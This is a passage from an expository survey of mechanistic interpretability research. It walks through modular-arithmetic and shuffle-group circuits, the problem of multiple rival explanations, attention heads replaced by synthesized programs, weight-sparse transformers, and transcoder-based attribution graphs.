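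cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

This gives step 66, the position of both the sum and 37. The network then scores each possible answer c as cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for c = 37 and lower for every other answer.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. The number 45 is at step 65, right next to 37, and scores 0.998. But the network adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five had equal weight, 37 would score 5 and 45 only about 1.4.

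Of the 512 units in the network's MLP, 433 closely follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those units' activations with the formula's values, accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the network perform much worse, while removing everything else reduced its error by 70%.

This account does well on all three standards. It correctly predicts which ablations do damage, it replaces more than 200,000 weights with five frequencies and their strengths, and anyone can run it on a new pair of numbers. The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the output scores and has a lower error than the network, which suggests that it describes a tidied-up version of the network. The account doesn't explain how the units multiply cosines when each unit can only add up its inputs and replace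 negative totals with zero. *Modular addition without black-boxes* later filled that gap by showing that the units together approximate an integral.

A later paper by other researchers, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), reports the same identities in an image generator that learned to add numbers represented by pictures.

Networks trained on multiplication modulo a prime looked much less tidy. Researchers who analysed them with the frequencies that suit addition found that they used nearly all of those frequencies. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the researchers were using the wrong coordinates. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so 2 is the second power and 4 is the fourth. To multiply 2 by 4, we add the exponents and look up the sixth power, which is 1, the same as 8 modulo 7. When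 we describe each number by its exponent, multiplication becomes addition on a circle, and we find that the network uses only a few frequencies. A researcher who kept the original coordinates would have concluded that the network had no short description.

### Two algorithms for combining shuffles

Addition on a clock is an example of a group. A group is roughly a set of actions in which doing one after another is always the same as doing some single action in the set, and every action has one that undoes it. The 120 ways to rearrange five cards form another group, in which the order of the actions matters. For example, if we start with just three cards, A, B, C, swapping the first two and then the last two gives B, C, A, but swapping the last two first gives C, A, B.

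Two teams trained the same kind of network on this task. The network receives two shuffles, passes them through a single hidden layer, and scores each of the 120 possible results.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices, which here are square tables of numbers. One can write a shuffle of five cards as a 5 × 5 table, with a 1 in each row to show where a card goes and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying two tables by the standard rule gives the table for the combined shuffle. The numbers on a table's diagonal add up to the number of cards that stay in place, which is 5 for the shuffle that changes nothing and at most 3 for any other. The network mostly uses a more compact 4 × 4 version, whose diagonal sum is always one lower. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

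1. Convert the shuffles a and b into matrices.
2. Multiply them to get the matrix for the combined shuffle ab.
3. Score each candidate c by the diagonal sum of the matrix for abc⁻¹, where c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c.

The score is highest when c⁻¹ undoes ab, which happens when c is the right answer. For addition on a clock, the matrices are 2 × 2 rotations and the diagonal sum is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the trigonometric algorithm is a special case. As evidence, Chughtai and colleagues ablated the part of the hidden layer that corresponds to the 4 × 4 matrix for ab, and the network did worse than guessing. Ablating the parts that correspond to a or b alone made no difference.

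Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and came to a completely different conclusion. In their account, the units check where single cards go. Suppose the first shuffle moves the card in place 5 to place j, and the second moves the card in place i to place 1. Together they move a card from place 5 to place 1 exactly when i = j. A unit that checks this move receives one number from each shuffle:

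| Place (i or j) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the second shuffle, for each i | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| From the first shuffle, for each j | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The two numbers cancel exactly when i = j. If the unit is active, the combined shuffle does not make that move. A negative total also leaves the unit inactive, so the network needs another unit with the signs reversed to detect those cases. There are 25 possible moves from one of five places to any of the five, and ruling out the wrong ones identifies the shuffle. The set of all shuffles that make a given move is called a coset.

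The second algorithm never multiplies matrices. Both teams had supported their accounts with interventions.

### What the proofs added

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks on five-card shuffles and found that both teams had described the individual units correctly. But neither account explains how the units work together. The matrix account doesn't show how the units carry out the multiplication. The coset account requires a unit's two inputs to cancel for the right pairs of shuffles, but many sets of numbers would do that, including some that would also nearly cancel for other pairs. A network that used those numbers would perform badly.

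The new account uses five points, evenly spaced on a sphere in four-dimensional space. Each shuffle moves the points onto one another just as it moves the cards. (With four cards, the points are the corners of a tetrahedron.) For each pair of points b and b′ there is a unit, or a few units that do the same job. Given the shuffles x and y, a candidate z gets the score

−Σ (b · gb′) max(0, a · (b − b′))

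where the sum runs over all pairs of points. Here g is the shuffle x⁻¹zy⁻¹, gb′ is the point to which g moves b′, and a is a direction that all the units share. The dot product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, is 1 for a point with itself and −1/4 for any two different points.

Pairs with b = b′ always contribute zero, because b − b′ is zero. If z is the right answer, g changes nothing, so every other pair has the lowest possible product, −1/4, which the minus sign turns into the highest possible score. A wrong z moves some b′ onto a different b, which raises that pair's product to 1 and lowers the score.

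This also explains why networks learned one kind of 4 × 4 matrix much more often than another, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. The smallest suitable set has 5 points for the first kind and 10 for the second, so a complete circuit needs 25 and 100 units respectively.

Wu and colleagues then tried to turn the accounts into compact proofs of accuracy, like those for the network that picks the largest number. Checking all 14,400 pairs of shuffles took 2.20 seconds on average. The proof based on points took 0.75 seconds, because the idealised network treats all pairs alike and needs only one run. This proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks but nothing for roughly half, so the average guarantee was 50.4%. The proof based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any network, and the team could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix account alone either.

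Many of the networks for which the proof failed did not fit the account. In some, the direction a differed between units, and others had no units for some pairs of points. For the 55 networks without these faults, the average guarantee was 91.7%. That figure is somewhat too favorable, because the team looked for faults where the proof had failed. But one can check for the faults in the weights without using the proof, and the networks with inconsistent directions also tended to have higher error.

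Interventions had not exposed the gap in the coset account. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account can't describe, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. They conclude that interventions can provide strong evidence against an explanation but gave only weak evidence for one here. A failed proof, however, is only weak evidence against an explanation. The coset proof may have failed because its assumptions were more pessimistic than necessary, so its failure doesn't refute the coset account.

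### Thousands of explanations for one small network

The shuffle dispute ended with an account that includes both earlier observations, but other disputes may not. Sutter and colleagues proved that almost any algorithm fits a network that does the task if researchers may use any map, however complicated. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the rival explanations in networks small enough for a computer to search. Their main example has two inputs, A and B, and two hidden layers of three units each. It computes XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true.

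The team tried the two usual ways of finding an explanation. One is to find a circuit and then interpret it. They found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's units as logic gates while staying consistent with the activations, and found 536 per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all.

The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for units that could implement it. The team tested two of the 56 ways to build XOR from simple gates within the depth they allowed. One checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. The other checks whether A is true without B, or B without A. Both matched the network perfectly under interchange interventions, and there were 159 perfect ways to match them to its units.

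As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one interpretation under the first strategy, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match under the second. The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

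Some of these explanations conflict less than they appear to. A circuit that computes XOR on its own can contain a smaller circuit that also does, without contradiction. The first strategy also doesn't test whether the discarded parts matter in the intact network. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they passed a standard causal test. Yet each correctly predicts the results of the interventions it specifies, so an engineer could use any of them to control the network. They conflict only as explanations of what the network does when nobody intervenes.

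Méloux and colleagues consider several responses. Researchers could accept many explanations as long as each helps them predict or control the network. They could prefer the simplest, although simplicity did not single out one explanation in these experiments, and having one extra unit seems a poor reason to reject a completely different algorithm. They could also adopt stricter causal tests that require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, or demand agreement between several kinds of evidence. Finally, a unique explanation may be unattainable, as in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

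### Choosing by explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi begin their paper on explanatory virtues with the shuffle dispute. They count a property as a virtue if it makes an explanation more likely to be true. They also give formulas so that different researchers can compare explanations in the same way.

Accuracy is P(x | E), the probability that an explanation E assigns to the data x that researchers used to form it. Fruitfulness is the same probability for data they did not yet have. The account of modular addition was fruitful in a looser sense. Nanda and colleagues used it to follow the network through training and found that the trigonometric circuit formed gradually before the sudden jump in the network's test accuracy, which came as the network lost what it had memorised.

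Unification depends on whether an explanation connects separate observations. For the observations x₁ to xₙ, the framework calculates

log P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) − Σ log P(xᵢ | E)

Suppose an explanation implies that two units are each active half the time, and always together. The probability that both are active is then 1/2, whereas multiplying their separate probabilities gives 1/4. The base-2 logarithms of these two values differ by 1 bit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this difference co-explanation when it is calculated for data already observed. Unification is its average over the data that the explanation leads us to expect.

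They distinguish three measures of simplicity. Parsimony is the number of things an explanation refers to, conciseness is its length in bits, and complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates it. The measures can give different results. A million digits of π take millions of bits to write out, but a short program can generate them. Parsimony is the least reliable measure, because it counts a very complicated thing the same as a very simple one.

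The physicist David Deutsch added the idea that a good explanation is hard to vary. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter visits the underworld. One could replace either character without changing the prediction. The modern explanation relies on the tilt of the Earth's axis, and a different tilt would produce different seasons. In the framework, an explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would increase

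log P(x | E) − k(E)

where k(E) is its complexity. With the sign reversed, this is essentially the minimum description length sum, L(H) + L(D | H), so an explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would make it compress the data better. The formula doesn't fully capture the problem with the myth, because replacing Demeter with another goddess leaves both terms unchanged.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply their list to four methods:

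- **Clustering** sorts inputs or activations into groups and uses a typical member to predict what the network does with the rest. It is testable and can be simple, but it gives no causal steps.
- **Sparse autoencoders** score well on accuracy, but their explanations may be easy to vary, because some features barely affect the output and researchers can always add more.
- **Circuit analysis** is strong on causes and testability. It is weak on unification, since researchers usually study one circuit at a time and have few general laws about which circuits to expect.
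- **Compact proofs** do best, because they measure accuracy and simplicity together.

The comparison is uneven because compact proofs only test explanations that researchers have found in other ways. Jaburi also worked on the proofs for the shuffle networks.

These verdicts concern methods, so we have to apply the virtues to the shuffle dispute ourselves. We can't calculate accuracy directly, because none of the three accounts assigns probabilities to weights or activations, but we can count the networks each account fits. The two older descriptions of the units hold for every network Wu and colleagues examined, while the account based on points holds for only about 55 of 100. No account is clearly best at unification. The account based on points explains why units have both of the properties the earlier teams noticed, and why networks tend to learn one kind of matrix. But the matrix account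 covers two network designs and seven groups, including addition on a clock. It is also the shortest, partly because it leaves out how the multiplication works.

The criterion of being hard to vary favours the account based on points much more clearly. The coset account would still hold after many changes to the numbers in its units, and the matrix account would hold whatever method of multiplying the network used. The account based on points fails if the direction differs between units or a pair is missing, and the proof depends on these same details. The framework therefore gives a good reason to prefer this account for the networks that fit it. Someone who cared more about breadth could still choose the matrix account, because the framework doesn't give the virtues exact weights.

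### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Some apparent rivals may be the same explanation in different terms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that modular addition circuits earlier researchers had considered different all implement a single abstract algorithm.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They can test whether two networks share an interpretation without interpreting either. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour, then measure how well a linear map converts one network's activations into another's. From these similarities they calculate a score called congruity. It is close to 1 if a network is no more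 similar to its own variants than to the other network, in which case the two probably share an interpretation. It is 0 if the network's own variants are always more similar.

They tried this on networks that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same solution. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so congruity may also detect partial similarity. On indirect object identification, congruity averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. If a small model and a large one share an interpretation, researchers could study the small one and apply the results to the large one.

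This doesn't remove the ambiguity in the XOR network. Two algorithms that fit the same network are equivalent only if they fit all the same networks, and nobody has shown that the two XOR algorithms do. The method also relies on knowing which parts of a network don't matter. Sun and Toneva decide this by finding a circuit, but a network may contain many circuits that work.

Another remedy is to design interventions for which rival explanations predict different results. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* distinguishes showing that a component matters from showing what it does. When neuroscientists briefly silence one brain region in a zebra finch, the bird's song suffers immediately, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. Silencing the region mainly disturbs other regions, but the first result alone would suggest that the region itself is essential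 for singing. Both original accounts of the shuffle network predict that damaging the hidden layer will ruin the network's answers, so that test cannot distinguish them. To test the coset account, one could change the numbers in the hidden units so that they still cancel only for the right pairs but nearly cancel for many others. The coset account as stated does not imply that the network would get worse, but the account based on points does.

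The same paper recommends checking what stays the same across separately trained networks and changing the level of description if necessary. When Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on five-card shuffles, both the kinds of matrix and the number of kinds varied between networks. They concluded that the general method was universal but the particular circuits were not. The later proofs suggest that adding detail can further reduce the share of networks an explanation fits, since the account based on points fits only about half the networks.

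Ayonrinde and Jaburi's belief in a single ideal explanation applies only to networks that generalise well. XOR has four combinations of inputs, so a network that computes it has little to generalise to, and a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network to compute several logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of functions rose to four. This resembles Cao and Yamins's principle that harder tasks have fewer solutions. But larger networks had more explanations. Language models are far larger than these networks and trained on far harder tasks, so experiments on tiny networks can't show which effect is stronger in language models.

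## Attention heads replaced by short programs: runnable explanations of language models

Researchers can write programs to replace individual parts of a language model, then check whether the model still works. Nobody has written a readable program that does everything a language model does, and language models are far too large for the exhaustive searches that found thousands of explanations for one XOR network. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) replaced attention heads with programs. Their work applies to language models the demand that an explanation be runnable, which began with models of the brain.

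### Writing a program for each head

In most language models, an attention head at a given word can draw only on that word and the ones before it. (Models actually work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The attention weights at each position add up to 1. If Aᵢⱼ is the weight the head gives to word j when it is at word i, its output there is

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

where vⱼ is the information the head copies from word j. In "Lily lost her ball", for example, a head at "her" might give a weight of 0.8 to "Lily" and divide the rest between "lost" and "her". The table of all these weights for a text is the head's attention pattern.

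Hayes and colleagues ran BERT, GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B on short children's stories and recorded the attention patterns of all 1,664 heads. For each head, they gave another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, a summary of the strongest weights and asked it to write a Python function that takes only the text and returns the whole pattern. The functions could call standard language-processing libraries, for instance to find the subject of a verb. They then showed Claude the sentences on which its program had done best and worst, and let it revise the program once. All the programs together cost about $150.

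The score for a program is the overlap between its pattern B and the real pattern A:

overlap = Σ min(Aᵢⱼ, Bᵢⱼ) / Σ max(Aᵢⱼ, Bᵢⱼ)

Suppose that at the third word a head gives weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to the first three words, and the program gives 1, 0 and 0. The smaller numbers in each pair add up to 0.7 and the larger ones to 1.3, so the overlap is 0.7/1.3, or 54%, even though the two patterns share 70% of their weight. By the same arithmetic, two patterns with an overlap of 69% share about 82% of their weight.

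The best program in the library for each head gave a mean overlap of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B. An appendix to the paper gives lower means for GPT-2 (61%) and TinyLlama (67%). Either way, the programs did much better than random patterns or evenly spread attention. BERT's heads were the hardest to fit, perhaps because they can also attend to later words.

For 95.8% of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama, the best program was one that Claude had written for a different head. In TinyLlama, the program written for each head had a mean overlap of only 28%, so most of the final score came from searching the library. Hayes and colleagues conclude that some programs are general enough to describe many heads. Friedman and Kitcher would count that as a gain, since a few programs then cover many cases. But many of the high-scoring programs are very simple, and programs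 that attend mainly to the first word of the text are the best match for a large share of GPT-2's heads.

### Replacing heads, and deleting them

A high overlap shows only that two patterns look alike, not that the program can do the head's work. To test that, Hayes and colleagues replaced heads' patterns with the programs' patterns in the running model, starting with the heads that had the highest overlap. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is high when a model gives low probabilities to the words that come next. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average, which would take it from 10 to 11.6.

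For comparison, the team gave heads programs from the wrong category, such as a grammatical program for a head that attends to the first word. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before they had replaced a tenth of the heads. The categories' typical patterns weren't different enough to pass the paper's own check, so some of the "wrong" programs may have been nearly right. That would have made the rise in perplexity smaller, so it doesn't weaken the comparison.

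Deleting heads is a harder baseline to beat than replacing them with the wrong programs, because deletion did much less damage. If a head contributes almost nothing, a program can replace it without harming the model, even if the program describes the head incorrectly. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B the right programs did better than deletion at every level tested, but in TinyLlama the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. Hayes and colleagues think the first heads they replaced were mostly attention sinks, which put nearly all their weight on the first word and pass on very little information. This would also explain why the wrong programs are so harmful, since they make a head that contributed little copy information from all over the text.

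The same problem affects the tests on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Models kept their scores with up to 30–40% of heads replaced, and Hayes and colleagues infer that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do. But deleting heads worked about as well as replacing them until roughly half were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama, so the scores don't support the inference for those two models. A more informative test would start with the heads whose deletion does the most damage, because a program could then succeed only by doing something useful.

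### What a matching pattern leaves out

The programs supply the weights Aᵢⱼ, but the network still supplies vⱼ, the information the head copies. For example, two heads might both attend to the most recent name, with one copying whether the person is male or female and the other copying whether the name is singular or plural. The same program would fit both heads perfectly but would not explain why the model needs two.

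A program can match a head's attention pattern without following the same rule as the head. Suppose the program picks out the subject of each verb, while the head picks out the most recent noun that names a person or animal. In simple stories the two rules nearly always select the same word, so testing the program on more stories of the same kind would not reveal the difference. The rules give different results for "The dog that Tim chased barked", where the subject of "barked" is "dog" but the most recent such noun is "Tim".

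Hayes and colleagues do not report how long the programs are, but length can be roughly estimated from the 3.5 million or so tokens Claude produced for fewer than 4,000 candidate programs. That is around 900 tokens each, or perhaps a page or two of code. In GPT-2, about 98,000 weights determine where a single head attends, so the program is much shorter than what it replaces. However, some programs may rely on the library spaCy, which usually analyzes grammar with its own trained neural network. Calling spaCy takes one line, but a fair count of the explanation's length would include that network, just as a fair count for a causal abstraction would include its alignment map.

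The weights that determine attention patterns are also a small part of the model. They make up about a sixth of GPT-2's weights, excluding the word and position embeddings, and the rest determine what the heads copy and what the MLPs compute. Replacing the attention patterns of a quarter of the heads with code therefore replaces about 4% of the non-embedding weights.

### Transformers that convert to code

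An earlier line of work avoided the gap between program and network by building networks that correspond to programs from the start. It began with RASP, a small programming language that Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). Its operations mirror the parts of a transformer. For example, a RASP program can compute, at each position, the share of letters so far that are "x". The program marks each letter 1 if it is an "x" and 0 otherwise, as an MLP could. It then selects all positions up to the current one and averages their marks, as an attention head could. For "xacx" it returns 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

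*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles RASP programs into the weights of a working transformer. Researchers can use these networks to test interpretability methods, but the compiler doesn't help with networks that learned their own algorithm.

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained transformers that can be converted into Python. Once trained, each attention head reads particular named variables and follows a fixed rule for which positions match. During training, a head can blend several variables or rules, but the procedure gradually narrows the blend to one. The networks scored above 99% on five of seven small tasks, including sorting and reversing short strings. On longer inputs and larger vocabularies they fell behind ordinary transformers, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting.

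Even the successful programs can be hard to understand. One that sorts up to eight symbols is about 300 lines long, not counting the table of weights that turns its variables into an answer. It uses many small rules of thumb instead of a general sorting method. For instance, one head looks for a 1 when filling the early positions and for a 4 when filling most of the later ones. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that larger programs may be no easier to understand than a network.

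But with the code, researchers can find errors that ordinary tests miss. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, examined a program that reports how often each symbol in a list occurs. It got every answer right on a random test set, but a search for counterexamples found that it answers six for a list of seven 4s. The code shows that the program counts the 4s correctly, but "7" is missing from its list of possible answers because no training example needed it. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and trained five new networks, and all five were right on all 335,922 possible lists of up to seven symbols.

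They also found that extraction can fail badly. Partway through training on addition, when the network could still blend its options, it got 90.50% of sums right, but the program extracted from it got 14.16% right. Such a program can be run and read, but it describes a different computation from the one that produced the network's correct answers.

### Extracting programs from ordinary transformers

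Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, first translate a transformer, trained in the usual way, into a program in a variant of RASP. If the step that rescales the network's activations is close enough to linear, the program gives the same outputs as the network on every input. But the program is very long, because it has a separate variable for every path that information can take through the network. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent letter in a string, it has 16,201,616 lines.

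The team then removes whatever it can without changing the network's answers too much, and replaces the remaining tables of numbers with simple operations such as "the same letter" or "the previous position". For the task of finding the most frequent letter, three lines remain, which count how often each letter occurs and favour the one with the highest count. A one-layer network trained on the same task yielded an equivalent program. The 16-million-line version meets the causal and runnable standards but explains almost nothing until pruning compresses it.

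Huang and colleagues accept a program if it gives the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs. The method worked for the eight algorithmic tasks on which the networks could handle longer inputs than they had seen in training, and for nine of the 14 formal languages on which they could do the same. It failed for the networks that could not generalise in this way. This fits Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view that the networks with good explanations are the ones that generalise well. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a short program, but they think parts of one might, which they have not yet tested.

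### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI tried to make language models themselves easier to understand. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each unit connects to only a few others. The team wrote 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one with everything else in the model fixed at its average value. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well.

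One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes (units or single channels that carry information) and nine connections. One unit is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), these connections alone are enough for the task, and the model fails without them.

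Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head converts a high average into a signal that one list is inside another. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute the average. When they tested the full model, it closed long nested lists with too few brackets, as did dense models of similar ability. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because it predicted a failure that nobody had used to find the circuit.

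Sparse models have readable circuits, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and making a model of fixed size sparser makes it worse at predicting text. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the best dense ones. As an alternative, they trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with learned maps between the two. When they changed the signal for the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and mapped that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other type.

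Later work suggests that how a model is trained matters more for interpretability than how many of its weights are zero. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, a far larger share than in dense models. But *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) studied image transformers whose smaller weights had been removed after training, and found that circuits took up a slightly larger share of the units than before the removal.

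Small circuits may also misdescribe the model they come from. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori repeated the experiment on simple English sentences. The sparse models again had smaller circuits on most tasks, and the circuits looked readable. Drori then invented a nonsensical task in which the model must follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about ten nodes for choosing between "he" and "she". Removing the right combination of parts can apparently create a behaviour the model never had.

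In the original model's circuit for "he" and "she", an attention head attends to the earlier name. In the extracted circuit, the same head spreads its attention evenly over the text. The circuit still does the task because the information the head copies is close to zero for every word except names.

Another test used sentences with two people, in which the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first. Drori searched for circuits only on sentences where the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. On sentences where both people had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong because they had used this shortcut.

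Drori set the removed parts to zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Zeroing gave smaller circuits, but Drori suspects that averages would have given more faithful ones. The results therefore don't refute OpenAI's circuits, and the bracket explanation made a correct prediction about the full model. But they show that a circuit can be small and perform well without being faithful. One reader suggested removing random or deliberately awkward subsets of the parts outside the circuit, rather than all of them at once, so that the search can't rely on one convenient combination.

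### What running an explanation adds to a causal test

Replacing a component with a program is an intervention, and it can show more than an ablation does. If the program repairs most of the damage caused by removing a head, it captures most of what the rest of the model needed from that head on those inputs. The program is also specific enough that someone can find where it is wrong, as with the seven 4s.

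But a program that runs successfully still need not take the same steps as the network. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, trained a specially designed transformer to return the larger of two neighbouring numbers, a and b, and extracted the formula

b + max(0, a − b)

They then removed the units that do arithmetic and trained the network again. This time an attention head found the larger number and copied it. A program written to imitate one network's outputs would replace the other equally well.

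Lindner and colleagues found something similar when they compressed a compiled sorting network into fewer dimensions. They trained the smaller network to match both the original's answers and its output at every layer. It sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs still differed noticeably from the original's. The original used a separate dimension for each position a number could move to, while the smaller network seemed to store the position as a single quantity. The program used to build the original therefore didn't exactly describe the smaller network.

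To tell such mechanisms apart, researchers need to make matching interventions on the network and the program. For a head that seems to find the subject of a verb, they could take the sentence about Tim and the dog, alter the network's internal record of which noun is the subject, and see whether the head's attention moves. They cannot make the matching change in Hayes and colleagues' programs, which take only text as input. The programs would also need an input for what earlier layers have computed, and researchers would first have to work out how those layers represent a subject.

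## Feature dictionaries and attribution graphs: explanations of large language models

To understand a language model, researchers usually look for features instead of studying single units, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model has more concepts to represent than units and so spreads each concept over many units. To find features, researchers train a second network to learn a dictionary, a long list of activation patterns that each ideally stand for one concept, such as the subject of a verb.

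### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary for the activations x at one point in a model.

1. An encoder computes a strength zᵢ for each feature i in the dictionary. It takes a weighted sum of the activations and replaces negative totals with zero.
2. A decoder multiplies each feature's pattern dᵢ by its strength and adds up the results, which gives the reconstruction x̂ = Σ zᵢdᵢ.
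3. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to bring x̂ close to x. It also penalises the strengths, so that nearly all of them are zero on any one input.

Suppose a layer has two units and the dictionary contains the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). We can write the activations (3, 4) as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). If the penalty is the sum of the feature strengths, it is 7 for the first version and 5 for the second, so training favours the single feature. To label a feature, a researcher reads passages that strongly activate it and looks for what they have in common.

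A sparse autoencoder re-describes the activations at one point but not the computation that follows. A transcoder re-describes the computation of an MLP by learning to predict the MLP's output from its input, again through a few active features, so it can replace the MLP.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If a model repeats the same concept in several layers, one feature can represent it in all of them. They trained these transcoders on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. The largest transcoder for the small model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on an average token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, of which about 235 were active.

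### From a replacement model to a graph

The replacement model substitutes the transcoder for all the MLPs and leaves the attention heads unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on text where the original 18-layer model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which leaves out the easy cases. The replacement model's top prediction matched the original's 50% of the time. The mismatches occur partly because an error in one layer changes the next layer's input.

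To study a single prompt, the team therefore builds a more exact "local" replacement model. They measure the gap between the transcoder's output and the real MLP output at every layer and position, and add it back as a fixed error term. They also fix the attention patterns and the factors that rescale activations at their values from the original model's run. The local replacement model then has the same activations and outputs as the original on that prompt. This match is not evidence for the explanation, because the error terms compensate for whatever the features miss.

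Freezing these parts makes the features' effects on one another easy to calculate. The direct contribution of feature s to feature t is

aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is a weight that stays fixed for that prompt. The contributions add up to the total input of t. In an attribution graph, the nodes are the active features, the words of the prompt, the error terms and the likely outputs, and the arrows are these contributions. The full graph can have millions of arrows, so a program removes the less influential parts. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

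*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Haiku correctly answers "Austin". In the attribution graph, the word "Dallas" activates features for Dallas, which activate features for Texas. The word "capital" activates features for capitals, which activate features that promote naming a capital. These and the Texas features together activate features that promote the word "Austin". The team concludes that Haiku does work out the state first, although a shortcut that skips this step also contributes.

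They tested this by changing features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made it answer with something other than a capital. When the team replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

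### How well the graphs describe causes

The swap to California is good evidence because the graph predicted a particular new answer and Haiku gave it. Many of the other checks are weaker. Ameisen and colleagues point out that interventions are "nearly forced" to confirm a direct arrow from one feature to another. With attention frozen, the intervention repeats much the same arithmetic that produced the arrow. An informative test has to measure indirect effects and the model's output.

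Most of the tests also check the direction of an effect, not its size. Setting features to zero often wasn't enough to change an answer, so the researchers had to push them to negative multiples of their normal activation. They usually tried several layers and used the one where the intervention had the largest effect.

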